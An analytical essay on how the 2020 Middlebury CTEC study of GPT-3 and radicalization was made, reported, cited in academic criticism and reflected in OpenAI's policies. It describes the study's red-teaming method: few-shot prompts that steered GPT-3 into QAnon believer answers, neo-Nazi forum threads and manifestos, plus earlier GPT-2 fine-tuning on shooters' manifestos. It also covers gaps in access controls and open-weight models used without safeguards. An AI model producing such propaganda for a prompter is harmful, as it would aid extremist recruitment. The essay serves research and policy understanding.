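# The reception and influence of Middlebury CTEC's 2020 study of GPT-3 and radicalization

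## What the 2020 study found and how the press reported it

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, published in September 2020, examined whether violent extremists could use GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to write propaganda. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who wrote the paper, worked at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in Monterey, California. They reported that a few examples of far-right writing were enough to get the model to produce more of it, in several formats and two languages. Journalists covered the paper within days, and academics, including the linguist Emily Bender, later cited it.

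People who cite the paper often conflate three claims: that a model can write text that passes for an extremist's, that extremists use models this way, and that such text draws readers toward violence. The two researchers gathered evidence only on the first. The other two were expectations, and the researchers mostly worded them that way, using "could" and "may".

### CTEC and its researchers

According to the Middlebury Institute's *Jason Blazakis*, CTEC took its present name when the institute revived an older terrorism research center and put Blazakis, a former official of the US State Department's Bureau of Counterterrorism, in charge. In 2020, McGuffie was its deputy director and Newhouse its digital research lead. Six months before the paper came out, they gave a talk on AI and online extremism, which The Middlebury Campus' *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020) covered. They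 argued that online communities sometimes inspire extremist attacks, and disputed the picture of the extremist as a lone wolf. That view explains much of what they later asked GPT-3 to write.

CTEC's future is uncertain. Middlebury's trustees voted in August 2025 to end the institute's in-person programs, and its last online master's programs will wind down in August 2027, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*. In August 2026 Soka University of America (2026) announced it had established a second campus in Monterey and would continue some of the graduate programs. Middlebury has promised to keep every center that can sustain itself. The institute's closure notice lists the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies as staying but does not mention CTEC, which was still publishing papers in 2026 with Blazakis as executive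 director.

### From training a model to prompting it

A language model learns from a very large body of text, its training data, how to continue whatever text it receives. A user can get it to write in a particular way by either fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a chosen set of texts. Prompting means typing a request for the model to continue from, which doesn't change the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt puts some examples before it. For instance, someone who wants to translate English words into French can type three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word alone, and the model will usually supply the French. The examples don't affect new prompts that leave them out.

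CTEC had tried fine-tuning first. In 2019 its researchers tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist material. To imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters, they trained it on a large collection of full-length manifestos. Training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest machine rented on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which they used to approximate what a group without a sponsor could manage. The model answered most prompts with convincingly radical text, but everything it produced sounded like a manifesto. It was also hard to turn a white supremacist version into an Islamist one.

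GPT-3 did not need the training step. McGuffie and Newhouse pasted in a few paragraphs, posts or question-and-answer pairs, and the model picked up the pattern. By their estimate this was "several magnitudes" faster, and it required no technical skill.

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and alter it, but GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's servers. Outside users reached it through an API, an interface for sending text to the model, and the two researchers used it through OpenAI's academic access programme. They acknowledged that running a model of that size independently took the resources of a large company. Access had therefore replaced skill and time as the obstacle. This is why they called OpenAI's own preventive measures "strong" and saw a larger danger in what they called copycat models, meaning systems like GPT-3 that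 someone runs without the maker's safeguards. Such models were still hypothetical in 2020.

### What the researchers asked GPT-3 to write

They wanted a spread of formats, because extremists do much more online than publish manifestos.

The simplest samples were zero-shot questions about the Russian mercenary force Wagner Group, the QAnon conspiracy theory and the American neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division. These tested what GPT-3 had learned from its training data. The researchers judged the answers generally correct, and those on Atomwaffen highly accurate.

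The forum samples came closer to the researchers' main worry. Iron March was a neo-Nazi message board that ran from 2011 to 2017 and from which Atomwaffen and other violent groups emerged. The researchers gave GPT-3 part of a thread in plain text, and it continued the thread with posts from several invented users who held slightly different positions within the same ideology. It also produced opening posts for new threads. McGuffie and Newhouse had earlier argued that a private forum keeps its members by giving them company, which a program that can write every user's posts could in principle also provide.

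The researchers gave GPT-3 two real anti-Semitic posts in Russian, each under a short English description. When given further English descriptions, GPT-3 wrote more comments in Russian. These had more grammatical errors than its English output but were understandable and consistent with the ideology. Finally, the researchers returned to the task they had given GPT-2. They gave GPT-3 the opening paragraph of the manifesto by the gunman who attacked shoppers in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. It produced polemics in several styles, including those of the Christchurch mosque attacker, a "sovereign citizen" who rejects all government authority, and an anarchist opponent of modern technology.

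Every printed sample came from the first or second attempt at a prompt, which guards against running a prompt fifty times and printing the best result. But the paper doesn't give the number of prompts or a failure rate, so readers can't tell how often GPT-3 failed. The forum results also depended on the model's settings. The researchers report no check on whether any output repeated passages from the training data. This matters most for the manifestos, because the real ones had spread widely online and reproducing a famous document is less worrying than composing a new one.

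### The QAnon example

QAnon grew out of anonymous posts on the message board 4chan in October 2017. Its followers believe that a cabal of satanic elites controls the world and that Donald Trump will bring the cabal down. The researchers asked GPT-3 the same questions about QAnon under two conditions.

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3's answers about QAnon were neutral. They described it as a series of cryptic posts by someone who claimed inside knowledge, and stated that there was no evidence for a link to military intelligence and that the posts had included anti-Semitic comments. McGuffie and Newhouse then added three question-and-answer pairs, written from a believer's point of view, to the start of the prompt and asked again. The new answers took the believer's view, affirming the insider's credentials and denying the anti-Semitism. Answers to questions on new subjects, including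 vaccines, also took this view.

Both runs used the same model and differed only in the text placed before the questions. This contrast is the best evidence in the paper because it isolates the effect of the examples. It shows that a person can steer GPT-3 with little effort, and that GPT-3 did not answer this way on its own.

The researchers went further and wrote that the primed model combined its factual knowledge of QAnon with the believers' worldview. One pair of answers does not fit that claim well. GPT-3's unprimed answer correctly treated the fate of John F. Kennedy Jr., the president's son, as a matter of QAnon lore and reported the claim that he had faked his death. Its primed answer was that the cabal had murdered him. A believer might hold either view, but the primed answer did not draw on the content of the unprimed one, and the researchers do not address the difference.

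### What the study did not measure

McGuffie and Newhouse define radicalization as a process of growing commitment to violent extremism. To link text to that process, they drew four criteria for radicalizing content from earlier research. Such content helps to build a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside one narrow ideology. It looks like genuine engagement in a large movement, whether or not the movement is large. It works under anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often and makes synthetic posts harder to spot. It also regularly and consistently passes on knowledge and narratives that influence thoughts, feelings and behavior.

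The criteria are a sensible list of what a recruiter would want, but they are a weak way to measure GPT-3's output. Anonymity depends on the message board and cannot be judged from a sample of text. Measuring influence on behavior requires readers, and the study did not test the samples on any. The researchers also did not score the samples against the criteria or test whether people could tell GPT-3's posts from human ones when the two were mixed. The section headed "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy" consists of two paragraphs about what synthetic forums might do.

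The claim that such text "would believably appear" in far-right communities rests on the judgement of two specialists. Their judgement carries some weight because they knew the real material far better than most people do, but they had requested the output themselves and knew which posts were synthetic.

They acknowledge much of this. Their conclusion calls for a survey of how believable and effective synthetic content is on different kinds of platform, and for tests of forums filled entirely by a model. They concede that the internet's role in radicalization is hard to pin down and that much of the research consists of case studies. They also say the threat might be smaller than they feared, because people deep in conspiracy theories distrust outsiders and might distrust synthetic text as well. But they add that where people already believe all media lie, the sheer volume of synthetic text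 could overcome that distrust.

The paper's recommendations do not depend on settling the matter. They include restrictions by the developers of powerful models, public education about synthetic text, detection tools that developers would supply with the models, online norms that favor identified and verified sources, and public advocacy of the kind that facial recognition had provoked. Almost all of these measures would suit commercial spam or election disinformation equally well, which may be part of why the paper came up so readily in discussions of other subjects.

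### From the paper to the press

CTEC released the study on 9 September 2020, as Anna Phillips recorded in the center's weekly news round-up, though scholars usually cite a version dated 16 September. Gizmodo Australia (2020) published a story the day after the release. It described the experiment as teaching GPT-3 to believe in QAnon, and said throughout that the researchers had "trained" the model on conspiracy content, neo-Nazi forums and manifestos.

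Gizmodo Australia was wrong to say that the researchers had trained GPT-3. That description suggests a lasting change to the model, but the effect came only from the prompt. It also makes the work sound harder than it was, when the paper's central point was that training was no longer needed. The mistake is understandable, because Newhouse had announced on Twitter that they "intentionally built a Q bot", and the paper itself loosely says that a user can "fine-tune" GPT-3 through longer prompts. Gizmodo Australia did report the most important point, that GPT-3's answers had been neutral before the researchers stepped in. It also reported that OpenAI had taken good steps against misuse.

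The authors also spoke to The Register, a technology news site, around the same time. According to Phillips, they explained how easily they had primed the model to produce extremist content and what they thought would reduce the risk.

Kyle Wiggers gave the study its longest treatment in VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*. He quoted the paper at length and repeated its call for cooperation between industry, government and civil society. But his article opened with the approaching US presidential election and a survey of political bots around the world, and it presented the CTEC study as evidence about misinformation rather than radicalization. It discussed bots running on GPT-3 instead of copycat models, which the study's authors had thought the greater risk.

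Wiggers also wrote in VentureBeat that GPT-3's manifestos explain how to justify violence and give instruction on anything from making weapons to philosophical radicalization. The paper does not support this claim. McGuffie and Newhouse were describing manifestos by real extremists, to explain why the genre matters, and none of the GPT-3 output they printed contains instructions for making a weapon. This error is much more serious than the use of "trained", because it credits the model with a dangerous ability that nobody had reported.

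Renée DiResta, then technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, took the study in a similar direction in an Atlantic article about the effect of AI on future disinformation campaigns. According to Phillips, she used the CTEC work to illustrate how people might abuse a model that can mimic many styles of writing. The study had itself warned of "machine-generated disinformation and propaganda", so she and Wiggers had grounds for this reading. But covertly swaying voters is a different process from slowly drawing someone into a violent movement, and text that works for one may be useless for the other.

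A smaller change of wording affected the claim about readers. According to the paper's summary, GPT-3 produces text that "accurately emulates" interactive, informational and influential content. Inkstick's *AI Will Make Extremists More Effective Too*, a later article on generative AI and extremist recruitment, reports that GPT-3 could generate "interactive, informational, and influential" extremist text. Wiggers had shortened the finding in much the same way. Without "emulates", a claim that the text resembles influential writing becomes a claim that it influences readers, which the authors had wanted a survey to test. Their request for a survey got little attention. The Gizmodo and VentureBeat stories omit it, though OODA Loop's *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization*, a trade-press summary from November 2022, includes it.

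By 2023 press coverage had also dropped the before-and-after contrast. That February, Brooke Borel opened Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* with the CTEC study and quoted three of the conspiratorial QAnon answers as GPT-3's replies to the researchers' questions. Borel did not mention the three biased pairs or the neutral answers GPT-3 gave without them. A reader would conclude that GPT-3 gave propaganda to anyone who asked it about QAnon in 2020.

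Borel quotes three answers as GPT-3's, but the researchers probably wrote the first one themselves. They state that they supplied three question-and-answer pairs, and the third pair in the printed sample contains this answer, to the question of who QAnon is. This is not certain, because they also put the same question to the unprimed model. If they did write the answer, the second one Borel quotes is hardly more informative about GPT-3, since it is the same sentence with "Yes" in front.

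The omission also distorts the comparison that follows in the article. Borel then asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built on a later version of GPT-3, about microchips in Covid-19 vaccines, chemtrails and whether Beyoncé belongs to the Illuminati. ChatGPT rejected the theories and called the microchip story baseless. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Borel about one likely reason. For the research behind the chatbot, 40 contractors had written and ranked answers, with instructions to flag conspiracy theories. That training may well have made a difference, but Borel's first questions were plain, and GPT-3 had also given neutral answers to plain questions in 2020.

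Shortly before, The New York Times had made a request that more closely matched the CTEC experiment. It asked ChatGPT for a paragraph about a supposed vaccine cover-up in the voice of a well-known anti-vaccine campaigner, which, like the biased pairs, gave the model a point of view to write from. ChatGPT complied, but it refused when Borel repeated the request word for word about a week later. Lowe expected users to keep finding new loopholes as OpenAI fixed old ones.

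## Its use in "Stochastic Parrots" and other academic criticism

Academics responded to the study almost as quickly as journalists did. On 14 September 2020, five days after its release, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, discussed it in a Twitter thread. She called the paper important, but her questions were mostly about GPT-3's training data, which the paper barely discusses. She asked how much extremist text a model must have been trained on to write like this, and concluded that systems trained on data too large to examine are "inherently unsafe". She also objected to the claim that GPT-3 has "knowledge" of conspiracy theories.

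Six months later, Bender made a fuller case with Gebru and other colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that ever larger language models carry financial costs and environmental and social harms that their builders had not weighed. It became one of the best-known critiques of the technology, partly because Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. It uses the CTEC study twice, for different purposes.

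### An example of fluent text

"Stochastic Parrots" first uses the study to make a point about how people understand language, which has little to do with extremism. Bender and colleagues reprint part of GPT-3's answers about the Wagner Group as an example of text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs, then argue that the coherence comes from the reader. People understand language by working out what the speaker believes and intends. They do this even with a writer they have never met, by forming a rough picture of who that person is and what they both take for granted. A language model learns only from the form of text, so on this view it has no beliefs or intentions to work out, and the reader supplies them without noticing. Bender and colleagues therefore call such a model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that joins up pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur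 together, without reference to meaning.

Any fluent sample would have worked here. The CTEC sample had the advantage that McGuffie and Newhouse used only their first and second attempts, as Bender and colleagues mention in a footnote.

### An argument about recruitment

In the second use, Bender and colleagues worry about deliberate misuse by people who want large amounts of plausible text and don't care whether it is true. They briefly mention automated term papers and social media bots, but develop only the case of extremist recruitment, for which they rely on the CTEC study. Their argument has several steps, and CTEC had tested only the beginning of it.

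| Step | Support in the CTEC study |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 can write as a conspiracy theorist | Tested: three sample answers produced a mostly consistent QAnon believer |
| Extremists could fill a recruitment board with such text | Partly tested: GPT-3 wrote forum threads, but nobody posted them |
| This would be cheaper than using human writers | Inference: the researchers did not compare the costs |
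| Visitors would believe they were among many like-minded people | Inference: the study had no readers |
| That feeling would draw more of them into the movement | Taken from earlier research on human communities |
| Some recruits would commit violence | Assumed |

The QAnon answers are an odd choice of evidence for a claim about message boards. The threads that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Iron March, the defunct neo-Nazi forum, fit that claim much better because they contain several users talking to each other. But those threads were also short, and McGuffie and Newhouse noted that GPT-3's limited prompt size kept it from reproducing a thread that had run for years. A recruit who came back every day for months would need the invented users to remember him and stay in character, and a handful of posts can't show whether they would.

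Some research supports the idea that finding company among extremists can lead people to commit to their cause. McGuffie and Newhouse drew on Robyn Torok's work on group identity and on the terrorism scholar Marc Sageman, who called the bond that can form in extremist communities "in-group love". But Torok and Sageman were describing groups of people, so their findings apply to a synthetic forum only if visitors believe its members are real people.

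Bender and colleagues worded the argument conditionally. They wrote that GPT-3 "could be used" to populate such boards, and described the harms that would follow if someone did so. A slide in Bender's September 2021 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), shortened the argument and dropped the condition. It cited the CTEC study for the statement that cheap synthetic text "can boost extremist recruiting", but the study contains no finding about recruitment.

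### The dispute over "knowledge"

McGuffie and Newhouse credited GPT-3 with "impressively deep knowledge" of extremist communities and set out to explore the boundaries of what it "knows". Bender rejected this wording in her thread because, according to the parrot argument, a system that has only had access to the form of language cannot know anything.

Yet both papers can use the same samples, because neither paper's argument depends on the other's view of the model being right. The CTEC researchers were asking what a propagandist could get out of GPT-3. For that purpose, "knowledge" can mean that the model answers questions about obscure groups without being given the facts. The recruitment argument holds equally well if GPT-3 is a "stochastic parrot", because a lonely visitor to a message board is affected by what the posts say and who he thinks wrote them, regardless of how the model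 produced them.

McGuffie and Newhouse called the information in GPT-3's Wagner sample "generally correct", while Bender and colleagues called it only "coherent and on-topic". The second description is safer, which matters more when someone relies on the answers. The sample correctly identifies Dmitry Utkin as a Wagner leader and a former officer of Russian military intelligence. It also wrongly describes him as a member of the Russian parliament since 2016 and as a deputy to the head of Chechnya, a post that nobody of that name has held. McGuffie and Newhouse rated the Atomwaffen answers even more highly, but these wrongly describe James Mason as the leader of the American Nazi Party. Mason wrote *Siege*, the book that the group admires, but he had only been a member of the party.

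These mistakes have the same confident tone as the correct statements around them, so a reader without specialist knowledge couldn't tell them apart. This fits Bender's account but doesn't prove it, since people who know a subject also make mistakes, and an error rate from 2020 is a poor guide to later models. A recruiter might not care either way, but someone who took "knowledge" literally and used GPT-3 to look up facts about terrorist groups would have been badly served.

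The two views also lead to different remedies. McGuffie and Newhouse mostly recommended controls on access and output, along with public education. Bender and colleagues wanted to start with the data. They describe a "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect undocumented text that is too extensive to document afterwards, and they recommend collecting only as much as the documentation budget allows. This restates the worry from Bender's thread more carefully, but the paper's evidence for it comes from a different source, an earlier investigation of GPT-2's training data that had found 63,000 documents from banned sections of Reddit and 272,000 from unreliable news sites.

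### From GPT-3's output to its training data

Bender's question about how much extremist text was in GPT-3's training data is hard to answer from the model's output. The neutral answers about QAnon and Atomwaffen could have come from news reports and encyclopedia articles rather than extremist text. The forum posts and the believer's answers followed examples in the researchers' prompts, so some of their style came from those examples.

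The sample manifesto labeled as in the style of the Christchurch attacker might be better evidence of what was in GPT-3's training data, because it matches his real manifesto almost word for word. If GPT-3 wrote the sample, as the accompanying text implies, it was very probably reproducing a document from that data. The sample is not evidence about the data if the researchers supplied it as an example.

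It is better to examine the training data directly. OpenAI never released GPT-3's, but some later developers have published theirs. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) examined Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text, built to train the OLMo language models. They cite the CTEC study among several reports of worrying trends in how language models handle extremist ideologies.

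They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and used four language models to classify each one as extremist or not under the British government's definition and two from scholars of extremism. As a check, they also ran a combined prompt that covered documents meeting any of the three definitions. A model that applies the definitions correctly should flag more documents under this prompt than under any single definition, and Llama 3.3 did not. The most cautious model, Gemma 4, flagged 390 documents under the combined prompt, and a fifth model, GPT-4o mini, confirmed 217 of them.

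Ashley Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that had passed both stages, ten for each definition. She classified ten as extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts called for violence. Another six were hate speech without a recognizable extremist narrative. The other 14 included news reports about extremism, partisan or violent writing that wasn't extremist, and political discussions from outside Europe and North America that she couldn't classify without more context. None of the 30 was jihadist propaganda, perhaps because platforms remove it more strictly.

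About half of the texts she read were therefore extremist or hateful. If the same share holds for the roughly 200 confirmed documents, the sample of 200,000 contains about 100 such texts, or 1 in 2,000. The rate for extremist texts alone would be closer to 1 in 3,000. Dolma contains around five billion documents apart from computer code, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, it would still include hundreds of thousands of such texts.

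Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they had no good way to find extremist documents that the first models had missed. That is reasonable, but the "half" comes from one person's reading of 30 texts and could be off in either direction, so the figure's order of magnitude is more trustworthy than its exact value.

The result supports Bender's suspicion that extremist writing gets into training data in large amounts. It also weakens the idea that such data are too large to examine, because researchers can estimate what is in three trillion tokens from a sample if the developer publishes the data. Finding and removing every extremist text is much harder. Most of the openly extremist websites that supplied the texts Mattheis identified had only one document each in the whole sample, so a list of banned sites would miss many of these texts.

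Her original question remains open. Dolma is not GPT-3's training data, although both draw heavily on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Finding extremist text in a collection also doesn't show how much of it a model must be trained on to write the way GPT-3 did. To learn that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of extremist text and give them all CTEC's prompts. A model trained on none might still do fairly well, because it could get the facts from ordinary reporting and the voice from the prompt.

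### Citations in surveys of language model risk

An October 2025 copy of Awesome LLM Papers, an online list of research on language models, lists McGuffie and Newhouse's study with 81 citations. The count is undated, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the study was cited fairly often for a short paper from a terrorism research center. Other scholars used it for quite different purposes, and the broad surveys of AI risk mostly no longer focused on recruitment.

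In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) accurately report the finding that, with simple prompts, GPT-3 can generate content that "emulates" what violent far-right communities produce, keeping the word that several journalists had dropped. But they list the study under disinformation, as an example of how someone might polarize public debate. They label the whole category an "anticipated" risk whose likelihood needs further analysis, and add that it is unclear whether malicious actors have any reason to pay for language models when simpler methods exist. That doubt also applies to the "cheap" recruitment boards described in *Stochastic Parrots*.

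In the same section, "Stochastic Parrots" suggests that the biggest disinformation risk may be false "majority opinions", where automated text makes a view look more popular than it is. This is the paper's closest match to the concerns of the CTEC study, which raised the idea of a forum that simulates a large movement. The paper's examples are bots in election campaigns and the flood of automated comments in a 2017 American consultation on internet regulation, but it does not mention the CTEC study here.

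Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) also favors general categories. Its chapter on misuse focuses on manipulative content and harassment, and emphasizes cheaper, more convincing and more personalized text. Recruitment into a violent movement could count as manipulation, but it is not one of the two main examples.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a large set of tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cites the study for an even broader claim, that language models generate "toxic and biased" language. GPT-3 did so in CTEC's samples, but in response to extremist examples rather than plain questions.

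Wang and colleagues' own tests are better evidence for both halves of that contrast. They had each model continue 1,200 harmless opening phrases 25 times each and counted the phrases that led to at least one toxic continuation. For the largest GPT-3 model, 31% did. With a neutral instruction, the figure was about 1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4, but an instruction that encouraged offensive language raised it to 99% and 100%. So GPT-3 sometimes produced toxic text without being asked to, and its successors rarely did unless instructed to. CTEC had used a single set of questions to show the effect of asking for such text.

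Toxicity is still a poor measure of what CTEC was worried about. Wang and colleagues measured it with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for rude or hateful language. In one of CTEC's synthetic forum threads, a user politely asks a neo-Nazi recruiter for an invitation to the group's chat server and thanks him. Perspective API could easily miss that reply, even though such posts would make a recruitment board look active.

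## What the study did and did not change at OpenAI

OpenAI was better placed than any journalist or academic to act on the study, because it decided who could use GPT-3 and had worked with CTEC on the same subject the year before. But there is little sign that the study changed what OpenAI did. The company had already banned the use of GPT-3 for radicalization three months before the study came out, and the closest it has come to acknowledging the study is half a sentence on a web page.

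### How CTEC came to work with OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, so that it could look for misuse before each new release. That August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* named four research groups that were studying the unreleased largest version, including CTEC, which was exploring how terrorists and extremists could misuse it. OpenAI promised that the groups' findings would "factor into" its decision on whether to release that version. It added that research on how convincing people found synthetic news had already made it more cautious. In one such test, by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI still released the largest version that November.

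OpenAI described the experience in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Irene Solaiman of OpenAI was the lead author, and McGuffie, Newhouse and Blazakis of CTEC were among the co-authors. One appendix contains CTEC's findings on GPT-2. Another sets out terms for research partners, who had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before publication. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. The 2020 study doesn't mention any such terms.

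OpenAI set up a larger academic access programme for GPT-3. It was free, and its application form listed potential misuse among the research topics, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on interviews with AI researchers. More than 15 universities joined within about four months. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company left much of the choice of research to the academics.

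McGuffie and Newhouse state only that the project was "made possible by" the access programme, so saying that OpenAI commissioned the CTEC study would be an overstatement, since it suggests that OpenAI ordered and paid for the work. Shevlane writes that a company can easily "commission" research of this general kind, but he means that it can give social scientists access and let them run experiments.

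The study was not fully independent, because the researchers relied on access that OpenAI could withdraw. Most of their findings were unflattering, and they printed pages of neo-Nazi text generated by OpenAI's newest product. But they also called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong" and considered copycat models the greater danger, which suited OpenAI's case for keeping GPT-3 behind an API. When it announced the API, OpenAI (2020) argued that this was "inherently safer" than publishing a model and losing control over who used it.

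Readers can judge the samples, but they can't check the verdict that OpenAI's measures were strong, because the paper doesn't specify which measures the researchers assessed. GPT-3 wrote the extremist text they asked for, so the strength presumably lay in OpenAI's control over who got access. That control had gaps. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without access of his own, got a doctoral student to run his prompts through GPT-3. For two weeks he posted the resulting self-help articles online without revealing how he had made them, and one became the top post on the forum Hacker News. According to Shevlane, Porr stopped because he chose to, not because OpenAI noticed.

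### A ban that came before the study

When OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020, it said it would cut off access for "harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). The CTEC study cannot be the reason for the ban on radicalization, but CTEC's earlier work on GPT-2 might be. Radicalization is an unusual item in a list of everyday online abuse, and OpenAI had recently worked with CTEC, which specialized in it. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the list.

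OpenAI revised the announcement on 18 September, nine days after CTEC released the study. In the new version, OpenAI mentions "some results from our academic partners at Middlebury Institute", the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The Middlebury results are very probably the CTEC study, but OpenAI doesn't name it or describe what it learned from it. OpenAI also says it was giving priority to applicants who wanted to study fairness and representation, which suggests that extremism was not its most pressing research interest.

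In July OpenAI promised to act against uses that cause harm. By September its revised announcement also covered uses intended to cause harm and applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users, and it described a review that every application had to pass before launch.

Given the timing, the study could have had some influence, especially if OpenAI saw the results before publication. But OpenAI gave a different reason for its caution: applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. That applies to spam as much as to extremism. A company preparing to sell access to such a model would have needed rules like these anyway.

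### The study's recommendations and OpenAI's measures

McGuffie and Newhouse addressed many of their recommendations to governments, online platforms and civil society as well as to developers. The table compares four of these recommendations with the closest action OpenAI took on each.

| Recommendation | Closest measure by OpenAI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and consistent restrictions by developers | Ban on radicalization; review of applications before launch | June 2020; by September 2020 |
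| Detection and filtering tools supplied with the model | Detector for GPT-2's text; tool that rates GPT-3's output for toxicity | 2019; by 2022 |
| Public education about synthetic text | An account of misuse, written for other AI developers | March 2022 |
| Disclosure of the risks by social media platforms | Ban on applications that generate tweets or Instagram posts | By February 2021 |

The measures in the top two rows are closest to the study's recommendations, and OpenAI had begun both kinds of work before the study. The other two match only loosely, because an article for developers won't reach the general public and banning tweet generators doesn't get Twitter to warn its users.

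OpenAI later relaxed some of its restrictions. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI dropped the requirement that developers wait for approval in October 2022 and the requirement that they register their applications that November. It relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring may catch misuse just as well, but it does so after an application has launched, whereas the approval process could stop a risky application from launching.

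### What OpenAI expected and what it found

By March 2022, OpenAI had nearly two years' experience of how people misused GPT-3. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes other than those it had feared. It had based its first rules and detection systems on risks predicted by "internal and external research", such as misleading political content, but then also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people using GPT-3 to play out racist fantasies.

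The "external research" may have included the CTEC study, but OpenAI does not name it. None of OpenAI's examples involves recruitment by extremists. The racist roleplay is the closest, but someone who acts out a fantasy with a chatbot isn't necessarily trying to recruit anybody. The lack of recruitment examples is only weak evidence that extremists were not using GPT-3 for propaganda, because OpenAI gave examples rather than a full count and could only see activity on its own servers, which a careful extremist had reason to avoid.

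OpenAI's early focus on long articles suggests that the study had little effect on its thinking. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits did little to reduce violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. McGuffie and Newhouse had been most concerned about forum posts in 2020, so OpenAI would probably have worried about short posts sooner if it had built its rules around their findings.

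OpenAI also conceded that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it could have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project. For later models, it used automated classifiers to remove some of this material. This filtering is closer to what Emily Bender and her colleagues wanted than to anything CTEC recommended.

The human feedback used to train ChatGPT probably did more than any usage rule to change how OpenAI's models answer questions about conspiracy theories. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Undark that the contractors asked to flag such theories decided for themselves what counted as one. He called this "tricky", because a few conspiracy theories are true and OpenAI did not want to be "the arbiter of truth". The contractors may well have disagreed about which claims to flag, though probably not about one as extreme as a cabal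 of satanic elites.

The article does not quote Lowe crediting the CTEC study. The feedback was meant to make answers helpful, truthful and harmless in general, which is enough to explain the instruction. By early 2023 OpenAI also had hundreds of contractors labeling material and a researcher studying how people could use ChatGPT to spread disinformation. The article also mentions outside fact-checking partners, but its only source for them was ChatGPT.

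### The rules in 2026

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. It prohibits using OpenAI's services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", but no longer mentions radicalization by name. It also prohibits election interference and political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The wording on terrorism and campaigning already appeared in a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*.

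Some of CTEC's samples, such as a manifesto justifying a mass shooting, would clearly break the current rules against promoting terrorism. The answers GPT-3 gave as a QAnon believer are harder to classify, because they don't call for violence or campaign for a candidate. OpenAI could still object to them under its general ban on manipulating or deceiving people, but the 2020 ban fitted them better because it covered drawing someone into extremism as well as the violence that might follow.

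OpenAI has also had more immediate reasons than a 2020 study to make rules about violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials, then describes training ChatGPT to recognize when a conversation is moving toward threats. OpenAI's concern there is that the person using ChatGPT might be dangerous, whereas CTEC was worried about the people who would read what a model had written.

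Anyone who wanted to repeat the CTEC study on OpenAI's current models might need permission. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", although the company can make exceptions for particular partners. Academics can apply for free use of the API through the *Researcher Access Program*, but they must still follow the usage policies. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses but warns that it may take "appropriate actions" over publications about misuse.

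### Models outside OpenAI's control

None of these rules applies to someone running another developer's model, and copycat models soon appeared. EleutherAI, a group of researchers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and publish the result, released a model with 2.7 billion parameters and then, in February 2022, one with 20 billion, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told Shevlane that people constantly complained they couldn't use even the smaller one, and that hardware for a model as large as GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

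For a while, the cost of hardware gave some protection that OpenAI's rules could not, but that protection has since weakened. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4, two of the models that Nikolaev and Mattheis used to look for extremist text in training data, are free to download. Someone with a copy of such a model can fine-tune it on manifestos, as CTEC did with GPT-2, and OpenAI cannot stop them by closing an account.

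OpenAI's current policy has one rule related to the problem. It forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models, on the grounds that this can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But protecting OpenAI from competitors would be reason enough for the rule, and it binds only people who use OpenAI's services, not developers who train models on text from elsewhere.

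## Later research on extremist text and influence operations

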